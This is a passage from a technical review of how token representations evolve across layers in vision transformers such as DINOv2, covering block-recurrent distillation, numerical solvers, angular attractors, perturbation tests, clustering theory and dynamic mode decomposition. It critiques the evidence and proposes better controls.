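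reViT's small lead over Raptor is hard to interpret, because Bulat and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and Jacobs and colleagues for 40. Depth-estimation scores are not comparable between the two studies either. When Bulat and colleagues tested the published three-block Raptor with their own linear probe, its error on NYUv2 was 0.567 metres, not the original 0.618.

Matching the final features does not test the block-recurrent hypothesis, but Bulat and colleagues also examined the intermediate states. For each student step, they used CKA to find the teacher layer with the most similar patch features. With eight experts, the best match was on average 0.23 layers from the same relative depth, and the last step matched layer 12. With one expert, the average distance was 1.54 layers, and no step matched a layer past layer 7.

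So a student that learns only the end point can still pass through similar states in a similar order, if it has enough weights. It is unclear how much of this similarity comes from weight sharing, because any network that gradually turns the same inputs into the same outputs may pass through similar states. A student with twelve separate layers, trained on the same loss, would provide a baseline without sharing.

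As depth increases, the expert with the largest router coefficient changes only a few times, and each one dominates a single unbroken stretch of steps. No term in the loss rewards this pattern. Bulat and colleagues compare the stretches to Raptor's phases.

However, the router's design makes unbroken stretches likely. Its only input is one number that increases steadily with depth. If each expert's score were a linear function of that number, any two scores could cross at most once, so an expert that lost the highest score could never regain it. The actual router is a small nonlinear network, so its scores can cross more than once, but they tend to vary smoothly with depth. Learning a separate set of coefficients for each step would be a fairer test of whether training itself produces contiguous groups. A match between the group boundaries and the teacher's max-cut boundaries would also be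 informative.

To test whether the experts do different things, Bulat and colleagues kept all the experts and mixing coefficients but changed which expert received which coefficients. They then measured CKA between the final features of the student and the teacher on 256 images.

| Number of experts | Reassignments tested | CKA as trained | Mean CKA after reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all 23 | 0.793 | 0.208 |
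| 8 | 64 | 0.849 | 0.202 |

Every reassignment lowered the similarity, so the experts are not interchangeable, and the feed-forward computation in this student depends on depth. The test is severe because a reassignment can disturb every step at once and the student is not retrained afterward. The result is evidence only about the student, since Bulat and colleagues did not rearrange DINOv2's layers.

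Removing one expert at a time was less informative. Most removals lowered CKA less than equally large random changes to the mixed weights did, and removing one of the eight experts raised it slightly. The experts that dominate the earliest steps mattered most, perhaps only because errors there affect all later steps.

### Using a numerical solver

A shared block applies one rule repeatedly, which suggests treating the rule as a differential equation and computing the steps with a numerical solver. Gruszczynski and colleagues tried this with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. They first had to define the velocity. If the block computes $F(z) = z + R(z)$, the velocity should be the increment $R(z) = F(z) - z$, because an Euler step of size 1 then gives back the original network.

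Standard software accepts any function as the velocity, so it is easy to pass it the whole block $F$ by mistake. Each step then computes $z + F(z) = 2z + R(z)$ and doubles the state before adding the update. After twelve steps the result is

$$z_{12} = 4096\,z_0 + 2048\,R(z_0) + 1024\,R(z_1) + \dots + R(z_{11}).$$

Layer normalisation keeps the updates at a similar size even as the state vector's norm grows, so later updates hardly change its direction. Running more steps should therefore help little, and Gruszczynski and colleagues found this when they trained a single block with each velocity.

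| Euler steps | Velocity $F(z)-z$ (%) | Velocity $F(z)$ (%) | Cost of the mistake (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.0 | 59.1 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 66.7 | 60.6 | 6.1 |

They summarise the loss as roughly 3 to 6 points, a range that describes a single block with Euler's method or Heun's, another solver they tested. When each solver step runs a stack of four different blocks, the doubling happens once per stack, and the loss with Euler's method is at most 1.6 points.

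They then compared Euler's method with two more accurate solvers. Heun's method takes a trial Euler step and averages the velocities at its two ends,

$$z_{n+1} = z_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[R(z_n) + R\big(z_n + R(z_n)\big)\Big],$$

so it evaluates the block twice per step. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) combines four evaluations. The table gives accuracy at equal numbers of block evaluations, all with the correct velocity.

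| Different blocks | Evaluations | Euler (%) | Heun (%) | RK4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 24 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| 2 | 48 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 48 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 96 | 66.9 | 70.1 | 67.5 |

Euler's method does best in four of the six comparisons, but several of the differences are within the 0.1 to 0.4 point variation between training runs. Heun's 70.1% stands out, but doubling the number of steps in that model lowered its accuracy to 63.3%. The equivalent RK4 run diverged.

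Gruszczynski and colleagues trained new weights for each solver, so the solvers had no common equation to approximate. Changing the solver changed how the network combines its block evaluations, which is why they treat the solver as an architectural choice. Their results therefore don't support the claim that a better solver makes the network more accurate by following its differential equation more closely.

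The experiment also doesn't test whether a trained network is close to a continuous flow. The Euler scores at 12 and 24 steps are identical to those of the ordinary recurrent model, so the step size was evidently 1 in both cases, and adding steps made the path longer, not finer. One could test this by replacing each step of a single trained network with two half-sized ones, $z \to z + \tfrac{1}{2}R(z)$, without retraining. If the network approximates a flow, its states at the original steps should barely change.

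Running reViT at a greater depth resembles the half-step test, but it doesn't keep the total movement fixed. With 24 steps instead of 12, reViT samples the feed-forward weights on a finer grid, yet every step still adds a full-sized update. The version trained with skipped steps tolerates this well, scoring 44.4 mIoU on ADE20k at 12 steps and 44.7 at 24, whereas the plain shared block of Gruszczynski and colleagues fails when run far beyond its trained depth. reViT's tolerance of extra steps is useful in practice, but it is not evidence of a continuous flow, because the total movement changes with the number of steps.

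## Following token directions from layer to layer

Jacobs and colleagues find that the direction of each token in DINOv2 appears to settle as the token nears the last layer. They call the regions where directions end up "angular attractors". If they are right, the late layers move tokens from many different starting directions towards a few final ones. The measurements are easy to make, but several of them would give similar results in a network without attractors.

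### Why the analysis uses directions

Raw states cannot settle while their length keeps growing. Norms rise steadily with depth for all token types in DINOv2, and Tomar and colleagues measured the 63-fold growth in DINOv3. A token can therefore move farther at each successive layer even as its direction changes less. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found both effects in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Its steps lengthened most steeply in the last third of the network, while the cosine similarity between successive states rose.

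Length also matters little to the parts of the network that read a token. Each layer normalises the tokens before using them, and a final normalisation precedes the classifier. It makes sense, then, to divide each token by its norm, which gives a direction $\hat x_\ell = x_\ell / \|x_\ell\|$ on a sphere of radius 1. Two measurements follow:

$$\gamma_\ell = \langle \hat x_\ell, \hat x_L \rangle, \qquad s_\ell = \arccos\,\langle \hat x_{\ell+1}, \hat x_\ell \rangle.$$

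One measure of a token's direction is $\gamma_l$, its cosine similarity at layer $l$ to its own final state. Another is its angular speed $s_l$, the angle it turns through in one layer. Just before the last layer, each measure determines the other, because $\gamma_{L-1} = \cos s_{L-1}$. For example, a token that turns by 30 degrees in the last layer had a similarity of 0.87 before it.

Dividing by the norm does not remove the norm's influence on the motion. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, write a token as a length $r$ times a direction $\theta$. For a simplified transformer that has attention but no feed-forward networks, and that normalises each layer's input, they derive

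$$\dot\theta = \frac{1}{r}\,P_\theta\,A(\Theta).$$

Here $A(\Theta)$ is the attention output, which depends on the directions of all the tokens, and $P_\theta$ removes the component parallel to the token. Longer tokens turn more slowly. An update of length 1 at right angles to a token turns it by 45 degrees if the token has length 1, by 5.7 degrees if it has length 10, and by 0.9 degrees if it has length 63. Directions alone are therefore not a complete state of the system, because the same update turns two tokens with the same direction but different lengths by different amounts.

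A falling angular speed has two possible causes. The updates may point more and more along the state, in which case the direction is close to a real fixed point, or the state may have become too long for the updates to turn it much. Measuring the angle between each update and the state would distinguish the two. Tomar and colleagues found that late updates are longer than the state, which hints at the first cause, but they did not measure DINOv2-Giant, the model behind most of the results below.

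Growing norms would also slow the approach to a genuine attractor. Karagodin and colleagues show that in a symmetric version of their model, all the tokens converge on one direction, but the angle between them eventually shrinks only as $1/t$, where $t$ is depth. If the network instead rescales the tokens to unit length after every layer, the angle shrinks exponentially.

### What the tokens of DINOv2-Giant do

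Jacobs and colleagues followed tokens through the 40 layers of DINOv2-Giant on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. For all three token types, $\gamma$ traces an S-shaped curve that starts low, climbs and flattens near 1. The types differ in timing:

- Register tokens turn slowly after the early layers and approach their final direction first.
- Patch tokens turn at an intermediate speed and approach theirs more gradually.
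- The CLS token turns sharply late in the network, and its $\gamma$ levels off only in the final phase.

Jacobs and colleagues take the S-shaped curves to indicate a directional fixed point, which is plausible for the registers. For CLS the two measurements conflict, because a token near an attracting fixed point should turn less and less, but CLS is most active near the end. CLS may only be entering the fixed point's basin of attraction when the network stops, but then the measurements end before it could settle.

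Angular speed also changes abruptly at the phase boundaries, which Jacobs and colleagues count as support for the block-recurrent view. This reasoning is partly circular, because angular speed is computed from the cosines between neighbouring layers. Those cosines are also the entries next to the diagonal of the matrix that max-cut divides, and the algorithm tends to cut where they are low. A jump in the speed of CLS or the registers is better evidence, since these few tokens barely affect the matrix.

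Even when every step uses the same block, the block's effect on CLS can change abruptly because its input has changed. Byra and colleagues split the weight matrices of bViT, their network with one shared block, into separate directions and measured how strongly the classification loss depends on each direction at each step. The ranking of the directions stays fairly stable over the twelve steps for patch tokens but varies much more for CLS, with a marked reorganisation around steps 8 and 9 in the first feed-forward matrix.

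### Similarity to the last layer

At the last layer, $\gamma$ is always 1 because it measures similarity to the final state. If we stopped at layer 30 and measured similarity to the state there, the curve would also end at 1.

The equal-step random walk used earlier as a null model for phases gives $\gamma_\ell \approx \sqrt{\ell/L}$. With 40 layers, $\gamma_\ell$ is about 0.50 at layer 10, 0.71 at layer 20 and 0.87 at layer 30. This curve is steepest at the start, where DINOv2's curves rise slowly, so DINOv2's tokens do not move like this walk.

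But the walk is an easy null to beat. If the updates are independent and may have any lengths, the same derivation gives

$$\gamma^0_\ell \approx \frac{\|x_\ell\|}{\|x_L\|},$$

so the curve simply follows the growth of the norm. Norms that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off produce an S-shape with no attraction at all. The informative quantity is how far $\gamma$ exceeds this ratio. Suppose a token's norm grows by 25% over the last three layers. Independent updates predict a similarity of 0.80 three layers before the end, so a measured 0.98 would mean that the late updates point largely along the final direction. Jacobs and colleagues plot both norms and $\gamma$, so the comparison needs no new kind of data.

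A large excess would not by itself establish an attractor. Suppose every layer adds the same vector $v$ to a token, with a different $v$ for each image. The token's direction approaches that of $v$ and its angular speed falls towards zero, but two copies of the token that start a distance of 1 apart stay exactly that far apart. An attractor would draw neighbouring trajectories together, so following only one trajectory per image cannot test for it.

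### Compact regions in a projection

Jacobs and colleagues also took 1,000 images from each of five ImageNet classes and projected the normalised trajectories onto a few principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The trajectories curl into compact regions that differ by class.

Some of that compactness may come from the projection. Five class means span at most four dimensions, so if the classes differ strongly, the leading components mostly show differences between classes and drop most of the variation within them. Suppose the class means lie 0.4 apart on the unit sphere, and images vary independently around their class mean by 0.02 in each of 1,536 features. A typical image is then $0.02\sqrt{1536} \approx 0.78$ from its class mean, nearly twice the distance between classes. In a two-dimensional projection, the image's distance from its class mean shrinks to about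 0.03, so the classes look like tight, well-separated clusters.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, measured a related artefact in the small language model Pythia-160M. He built an artificial flow in all 768 dimensions, where every step was a linear map plus a constant offset and noise. Projected onto 16 principal components, the flow looked curved, and a quadratic model outperformed a linear one by 88% of the margin found for the real network.

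Separate end regions are also unsurprising, because a linear probe can already separate the classes well using DINOv2's final features. Attraction would further require images of the same class to move closer together with depth, relative to images of other classes, in the full space.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, made a comparison of this kind in three language models. They subtracted the mean distance within a semantic category from the mean distance to everything outside it. This difference peaked in the middle-to-late layers and vanished when they shuffled the category labels or used an untrained network. Both controls are worth copying. However, the difference also grows when rising norms increase all distances by the same factor. Normalising the tokens and dividing the within-category distance by the between-category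 distance would fix this.

Quemy tested attraction more directly, using the language model Pythia. If states drift towards common regions, their updates should tend to point where other states are dense. He averaged each vocabulary token's states over many contexts, estimated the direction of increasing density from the 48 nearest neighbours and compared it with the token's actual update. The update pointed towards higher density for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% in a shuffled baseline that paired each update with another token's density direction. The figure was 100% in artificial flows built to move towards dense regions, so the method can detect the effect when it exists. He also found that 4 to 45% of the explainable motion was rotational, so descent on a single landscape cannot account for all of it. These results don't show that DINOv2 lacks attractors, since Pythia is a language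 model and the main test uses averaged states, but one could run the same test and baseline on DINOv2's token directions.

### Disturbing a token

To see what happens to neighbouring trajectories, Jacobs and colleagues add random noise to a token after layer $\ell$ and let the network continue:

$$\tilde x_\ell = x_\ell + \varepsilon u, \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

They compare the final direction with the undisturbed one through the cosine distance $1 - \cos\delta$, where $\delta$ is the angle between them, and divide by $|\varepsilon|$ to get a sensitivity. On average the disturbed path bends back towards the original. For patch tokens, the sensitivity falls roughly log-linearly as the noise enters at later layers, which they interpret as attenuation. For CLS it rises when the noise enters late, which they interpret as information accumulating at the readout. (Their figure caption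 describes the patch sensitivity as falling with *remaining* depth, which would be the opposite trend. The main text's version is used here.)

Norm growth alone can bring a disturbed token's direction back toward the original, even if no layer reduces the disturbance. Suppose a state has length 10, and a disturbance of length 1 at right angles to it turns it by 5.7 degrees. If later layers add the same vectors to the original and disturbed states, along the original direction, until the original has length 100, the disturbance still has length 1 but the angle between the two states falls to 0.57 degrees.

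The norm also distorts comparisons between injection layers. Suppose norms grow by a factor $g$ per layer, and each layer multiplies the angle between the two paths by $m$, so that directions contract when $m < 1$. A small disturbance of fixed length $a$ starts at an angle of about $a/\|x_\ell\|$ and ends at

$$\delta_L \approx \frac{a}{\|x_\ell\|}\, m^{L-\ell}.$$

Adding the noise one layer later multiplies this by $1/(gm)$. In the table, $g = 1.46$, the average growth factor per step that gives 63-fold growth over eleven steps.

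| Norm growth $g$ | Angle factor $m$ | Change in final angle for each layer of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (contraction) | +11% |
| 1.46 | 0.9 (contraction) | −24% |
| 1.46 | 1.0 (neutral) | −31% |
| 1.46 | 1.1 (expansion) | −38% |

Norms grow so fast here that later disturbances have a smaller effect whether directions contract or expand, so the falling curve for patch tokens is not evidence of contraction. If norms were constant, contraction would give later disturbances a larger effect, because fewer layers would remain to shrink them.

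The rising curve for CLS may be the better evidence. If the norm of CLS is still growing, the final angle can rise with later injection only if $gm < 1$, which means the layers shrink the angle faster than the norm grows. Late layers may do this by rebuilding much of the CLS token from the patches, which would overwrite earlier errors in it. This explanation would fit the token's sharp late turn, but nobody has tested it.

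A better protocol scales the disturbance to the state:

$$\tilde x_\ell = x_\ell + \eta\,\|x_\ell\|\,v,$$

where $v$ is a random unit vector at right angles to $x_\ell$. With $\eta = 0.05$, every disturbance starts at 2.9 degrees, at every layer and for every token type. This makes the injection layers comparable, and it also makes CLS, registers and patches comparable if their norms differ. Norm growth *after* the injection still shrinks the angle, so one has to compare the two. If the angle falls from 2.9 to 1.0 degrees while the norm doubles, doubling accounts for a fall to about 1.4 degrees and the layers have corrected the rest.

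Reporting the angle instead of the cosine distance would also make the measured sensitivity depend less on the noise size. For small angles, $1-\cos\delta$ is about $\delta^2/2$, so halving the noise quarters the cosine distance. Dividing by $|\varepsilon|$ then halves the measured sensitivity, although the network has not changed.

The result also depends on which tokens receive the noise. If only one token does, the others still hold correct information and can restore it through attention. Adding noise to all tokens at once tests the whole state.

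Small random noise is a weak test for basins, because a network may be insensitive to most random directions. A better test would move all the tokens part of the way from one image's state to that of an image from another class. If each class has a basin, the final direction should stay near the first class as the tokens are moved further, then switch at some point rather than change gradually. Fernando and Guitchounts tried large displacements in Llama, replacing states with points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. They report attractor-like behaviour only in the lower layers, whereas Jacobs and colleagues find the strongest attraction in late layers. But points in that plane lack all the variation outside it, so the layers may process them differently from real states. Mixtures of two real states would be closer to the layers' normal inputs.

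### Running a shared block for extra steps

The most direct way to test for an attractor is to keep applying the map, which is possible in a network with one shared block. When Gruszczynski and colleagues ran their twelve-step bViT on CIFAR-100 for longer, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 2.9% at 60 steps and 1.7% at 108, close to the chance level of 1%. Growing norms cannot explain the collapse, because the CLS token is normalised before it reaches the classifier. The token's direction must have left the region where the classifier is accurate.

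They describe what the network learns as a "finite-horizon computation", one that gives the right answer after a set number of steps. Training measures the loss only at step 12, so nothing trains the block to hold the answer afterwards. If the block turned every state by 10 degrees at each step, a state that started at 0 degrees would be at 120 degrees after 12 steps and at 240 degrees after 60, but only its position at step 12 would affect the loss.

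Training can provide such a reason. Gruszczynski and colleagues divided the computation into stages of twelve steps, applied the classification loss at the end of each stage, and blocked gradients between stages. They then ran the trained networks for four or eight extra stages.

| Stages in training | Accuracy at trained length (%) | Four stages more (%) | Eight stages more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
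| 1 (12 steps) | 65.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 (24 steps) | 65.0 | 59.9 | 46.7 |
| 4 (48 steps) | 63.9 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| 8 (96 steps) | 63.5 | 63.0 | 61.3 |

The network trained with eight stages still reaches 61.3% after 192 steps, twice its trained length. Its accuracy keeps falling, so it may be drifting slowly rather than resting at a fixed point. The stability also comes with lower accuracy on this task. A network trained for 96 steps with a loss only at the end, which doesn't reward settling, scores 67.6%, about four points more than the staged version at the same length.

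Gruszczynski and colleagues also tried solvers that search directly for a fixed point, a state with $z = F(z)$, but these diverged. This is weaker evidence than the collapse in accuracy, because an iterative solver can fail even when a solution exists. The equation also requires the update to be zero, whereas a block that normalises its input can keep lengthening a token whose direction no longer changes. A fairer test would search for states whose update points along the state itself.

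The larger bViT trained on ImageNet is also still changing in its last steps. When Byra and colleagues read out the classification after each step, accuracy stayed low at first and rose sharply after about six steps. The CLS token's attention peaked on the labelled object most often around the middle of the computation, then less often, while classification continued to improve.

This may not carry over to DINOv2. bViT's single shared block has to handle early, middle and late processing with the same weights, whereas an ordinary network can use separate weights for its last phase. That phase could be contracting even if no single map for the whole network is. But a loss on the final features alone does not push an ordinary network to settle any more than bViT's training does.

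One can apply an ordinary network's last layer again and see whether the token directions change. If they stay the same, that is good evidence of a fixed point, but a change means little because the layer never received its own output during training. One can use a surrogate to test for attraction within a phase. In the three-block copy of DINOv2 ViT-B, the first block runs seven times, and one could run it nine times before the second block starts. If the phase ends near an attractor, the two extra steps should barely change the block's output. This test needs a copy trained without Raptor's depth scaling, which supplies the layer number. A positive result would still be evidence about the copy and not necessarily the original, because training rewards the copy for shrinking its own errors.

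### Looped language models

Some language models repeat blocks by design, and their trajectories seem to slow down within a loop. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a twelve-layer model the size of GPT-2 in which layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7 each form a loop. The updates shrink quickly within a loop, usually in 5 to 10 passes, and the state makes a larger jump between loops. Pappone and colleagues describe this as small refinements inside a block and a coarser drift from one block to the next. This pattern resembles the description of DINOv2 in which tokens move steadily within a phase and change speed at its boundary.

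They quantify the contrast by dividing the length of the jump between loops by the average step length in the preceding loop, and find ratios well above 1. But the ratio depends on how long the loop runs. If the first step has length 1 and each later step is half as long as the one before, the average is 0.39 over five passes and 0.10 over twenty. A jump of length 1, the same length as the first step, then gives a ratio of 2.6 for five passes and 10 for twenty. Comparing the jump with the first step would be more informative.

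Shrinking steps suggest that a loop is approaching a resting point, but they may level off before reaching zero. The cosine between consecutive updates settles at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each update turns by roughly 50 to 60 degrees. Equal steps that turn by 60 degrees in a plane trace a hexagon and return to their starting point after six passes, so a loop can stay in a bounded region without having a fixed point. Pappone and colleagues note that rotation can keep the step size at a small nonzero value, and they stop a loop when consecutive updates become alike rather than when they vanish. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports "orbiting" states in a large looped language model on prompts that require numerical reasoning.

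The training conditions may explain why these loops are more stable than bViT. Pappone and colleagues inject random noise each time a looped block runs, so the block has to learn to work from disturbed states, whereas bViT was trained without this noise. The evidence from Pappone and colleagues comes from one small model. Training a shared-block vision transformer with the same noise and then running it past its trained depth would show whether noise alone makes it settle.

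## Fitting low-rank and linear models to the layer updates

One token's trajectory does not show whether the other tokens move with it. If hundreds of tokens turn along the same few directions, a small linear model might describe many layers at once. To test this, Jacobs and colleagues measured how similar the tokens' updates are within each layer of DINOv2-Giant, then used dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) to fit a linear map to the states.

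### Stable rank and coherence

Both measures use the angular update $\Delta_i = \hat x^{(i)}_{\ell+1} - \hat x^{(i)}_\ell$, the change in token $i$'s direction over one layer. Stacking the updates as rows gives a matrix $U$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Its stable rank is

$$r_s = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

the total squared movement divided by the squared movement along the strongest direction. It is 1 if all the updates lie on one line, and $n$ if they spread evenly over $n$ directions. Coherence is the average cosine between the $N$ updates and their mean $\bar\Delta$:

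$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \bar\Delta\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\bar\Delta\|}.$$

Suppose four tokens have the updates (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The total squared movement is 40, of which 36 is along the first axis, so the stable rank is 40/36 ≈ 1.11. The mean update is (3, 0), and the coherence is 0.95. If the updates are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the stable rank is still 1.11, but the coherence drops to 0.32 because half the tokens move in the opposite direction along the first axis.

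High coherence implies low rank, but the converse does not hold. When all updates have the same length, at least a share $\kappa^2$ of the squared movement lies along the mean update, so $r_s \le 1/\kappa^2$.

In DINOv2-Giant, the stable rank of the updates falls steadily with depth and reaches about six in the last phase. The coherence of the patch tokens rises sharply and peaks late. A stable rank of six is low, since 256 independent random updates in the model's 1,536 dimensions would have a stable rank of about 129. But it only means that the strongest direction carries a sixth of the squared movement, and the rest could be spread over hundreds of directions. Jacobs and colleagues also report an effective rank near six. The usual formula for effective rank uses all the singular values, so the effective rank is better evidence that the updates stay in a small subspace.

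The bound also limits coherence to 0.41 when the stable rank is six, if both measures use the same tokens and the updates have equal length. Jacobs and colleagues do not specify which tokens and images go into $U$, so the two curves are hard to compare.

### Tokens as interacting particles

Jacobs and colleagues compare the late movement of the patches to a mean-field process, in which each particle responds to the average of all the others. There is a mathematical theory of attention along these lines. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat tokens as particles and prove that attention makes them cluster. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) summarises the result as clustering around limits that depend on the tokens' initial values. In a simple version on the unit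 sphere, token $i$ moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\langle x_i, x_k\rangle}}.$$

Here $t$ is depth, $P_{x_i}$ again keeps the token on the sphere, and $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens.

For two tokens at an angle $\varphi$, the equation becomes $d\varphi/dt = -2w\sin\varphi$, where $w$ is each token's attention weight on the other. The angle shrinks towards zero from any starting value except 180 degrees, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. For tokens at right angles, $w$ is 0.27 when $\beta = 1 $ but only 0.007 when $\beta = 5$, so tokens that start far apart move together very slowly if attention is very selective. This helps explain a result in the overview *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025), where tokens stay in several clusters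 for a long time before they merge.

These results usually require weights that are fixed and the same at every layer, query, key and value matrices that are symmetric or the identity, and no feed-forward network. The clustering theorems also describe infinite depth, whereas DINOv2-Giant has 40 layers. Newer work often keeps some of these assumptions. Bethencourt de León and Holm, for example, use fixed weights and a single attention head. If the block-recurrent hypothesis is right, identical weights are a reasonable approximation within a phase, but the other assumptions remain unrealistic.

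### Random and trained weights

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumption about weights. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, give every layer its own random value matrix, as in a network before training. They keep the query and key matrices fixed and leave out the feed-forward networks. In the limit of infinite depth, two tokens end up pointing either in the same direction or in opposite directions. The second outcome has a positive probability only if

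$$\cosh(2\beta) > d - 2,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For the 1,536 dimensions of DINOv2-Giant this requires $\beta$ above about 4.0. In simulations with 4 to 10 dimensions, the change occurred near the predicted $\beta$. Opposite pairs also appeared with more than two tokens, although the proof covers only two.

Fedorov and colleagues also trained an attention-only vision transformer with 128 layers on CIFAR-10. It reached higher accuracy when its value matrices started as random and independent than when they all started as the identity. This shows that the starting weights affect training, but it doesn't show that tokens in a trained network separate into opposite groups.

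Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, keep attention fixed and train a simplified feed-forward network at each depth, with a penalty on large weights. The trained tokens go through three stages. Attention first pulls them into a cluster, they stay there through the middle layers, and the feed-forward networks can push them out again just before the output. An early push would be wasted, because attention would pull the tokens back before they reached the end. The penalty therefore favours waiting. For a network of total depth $T$, Isobe and colleagues prove that the energy gap between the tokens and a clustered state is at most

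$$C\big(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\big),$$

with constants $C$ and $a$ that do not depend on $T$. The gap can be large only near the two ends, and making the network deeper lengthens the middle stage. The theorem assumes that the tokens start with some bias towards a cluster and that the loss cannot vary too much relative to the penalty. Isobe and colleagues reproduced the three stages in simulations of 64 tokens in two dimensions, but they did not test pretrained transformers.

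### Comparing the theory with DINOv2

Coherence mainly detects tokens moving in parallel rather than clustering. Suppose two tokens point at −30 and 30 degrees. If they move closer together, to −20 and 20 degrees, their coherence is 0.42. If both turn by 10 degrees to −20 and 40 degrees, it is 0.87, although they are as far apart as before. When tokens converge evenly on a common centre, their coherence is roughly the sine of their angle from it, so it falls as the cluster tightens. The late rise in coherence in DINOv2 therefore suggests that the patches shift as a group. Jacobs and colleagues say that the patches converge towards their mean direction. They could check this by measuring the angles between patches of the same image at each layer.

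Jacobs and colleagues found class-dependent regions in projected trajectories, but this finding doesn't test the theory either, because it comes from comparing different images, and the theory describes tokens within one image.

| Prediction | Assumed weights | Evidence from DINOv2-Giant |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens of an image draw together | fixed | untested |
| Several clusters persist before merging | fixed, with selective attention | untested |
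| Some tokens end up pointing in opposite directions | random | untested |
| Tokens leave the cluster near the output | trained feed-forward networks | CLS turns sharply late, but no one has tested for an earlier cluster |

A group shift late in the network would fit the third stage described by Isobe and colleagues, in which the feed-forward networks push a tight cluster in one direction. But Isobe and colleagues describe the end of the network as an escape from a resting state, while Jacobs and colleagues interpret the last phase as settling, and these accounts cannot both be right about the same tokens.

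The tokens might also move together without interacting. A layer that adds the same vector to every patch produces high coherence and a low rank, and turns all the patches towards that vector. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) proposes a related mechanism, in which each layer tilts tokens towards the principal eigenvector of the product of its output and value matrices. The effect is clearest when all layers share weights. Such a fixed pull is the simpler explanation if the mean update in DINOv2 points in the same direction for every image, but interaction between tokens is more likely if the update depends on the image's other patches.

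### How DMD works

DMD fits a matrix $A$ that maps each state to the next, and the eigenvalues of $A$ then describe how the system behaves. Jacobs and colleagues apply it separately to CLS, register and patch tokens, in four steps.

1. Average the tokens of one type at each layer and divide the result by its length. This gives unit vectors $x_0, \dots, x_L$. Put the first $L$ of them into a matrix $X_1 = [x_0, \dots, x_{L-1}]$ and the same sequence shifted by one layer into $X_2 = [x_1, \dots, x_L]$. The aim is $X_2 \approx A X_1$.
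2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $X_1$ and keep only the $r$ largest singular values, so that $X_1 \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$. Jacobs and colleagues use $r = 10$.
3. Compute the reduced operator $\tilde A = U_r^\top X_2 V_r \Sigma_r^{-1}$, an $r$ by $r$ matrix that describes the motion within the $r$ retained directions.
4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and eigenvectors $w_j$ of $\tilde A$. Each eigenvector corresponds to a mode $\phi_j = X_2 V_r \Sigma_r^{-1} w_j$, a pattern in the full space that the map multiplies by $\lambda_j$ at each layer.

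Each layer multiplies a mode's size by $|\lambda_j|$ and rotates the mode by the angle of $\lambda_j$ in the complex plane. Over 40 layers, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 67% of its size, while one with 0.95 keeps 13% and one with 0.90 keeps 1.5%.

For all three token types in DINOv2-Giant, the eigenvalues lie just inside the unit circle and close to the positive real axis. The CLS eigenvalues are closest to 1, which Jacobs and colleagues interpret as CLS having the longest memory. The register eigenvalues are slightly more spread out, and the patch eigenvalues show the most contraction and rotation. The singular values of the stacked states fall off fastest for patches, then registers, then CLS.

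### An exact fit with misleading eigenvalues

Suppose a direction in the plane halves its angle at each layer, going from 40 to 20 to 10 degrees and on towards a fixed point at 0. Let $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the unit vectors at the first three angles. They satisfy

$$x_2 = 1.462\,x_1 - 0.508\,x_0,$$

so exactly one linear map takes $x_0$ to $x_1$ and $x_1$ to $x_2$. Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 1.462\lambda + 0.508 = 0$, which gives 0.89 and 0.57.

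A linear map can leave a unit vector unchanged only if it has an eigenvalue of 1, and neither eigenvalue here is 1. The fitted map therefore has no fixed point except zero, although it reproduces all three states without error. Its next prediction points at 4.8 degrees, close to the correct 5, but has a length of 0.97. Iterating the map further shrinks the state by 11% per step and turns it toward −2.6 degrees instead of 0. An analyst who saw only the eigenvalues would conclude that every state decays.

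The eigenvalues also depend on which part of the trajectory the fit uses. If the angles are 4, 2 and 1 degrees, the same halving rule gives eigenvalues of 0.999 and 0.50. An eigenvalue can therefore move closer to 1 without any change in the network's rule.

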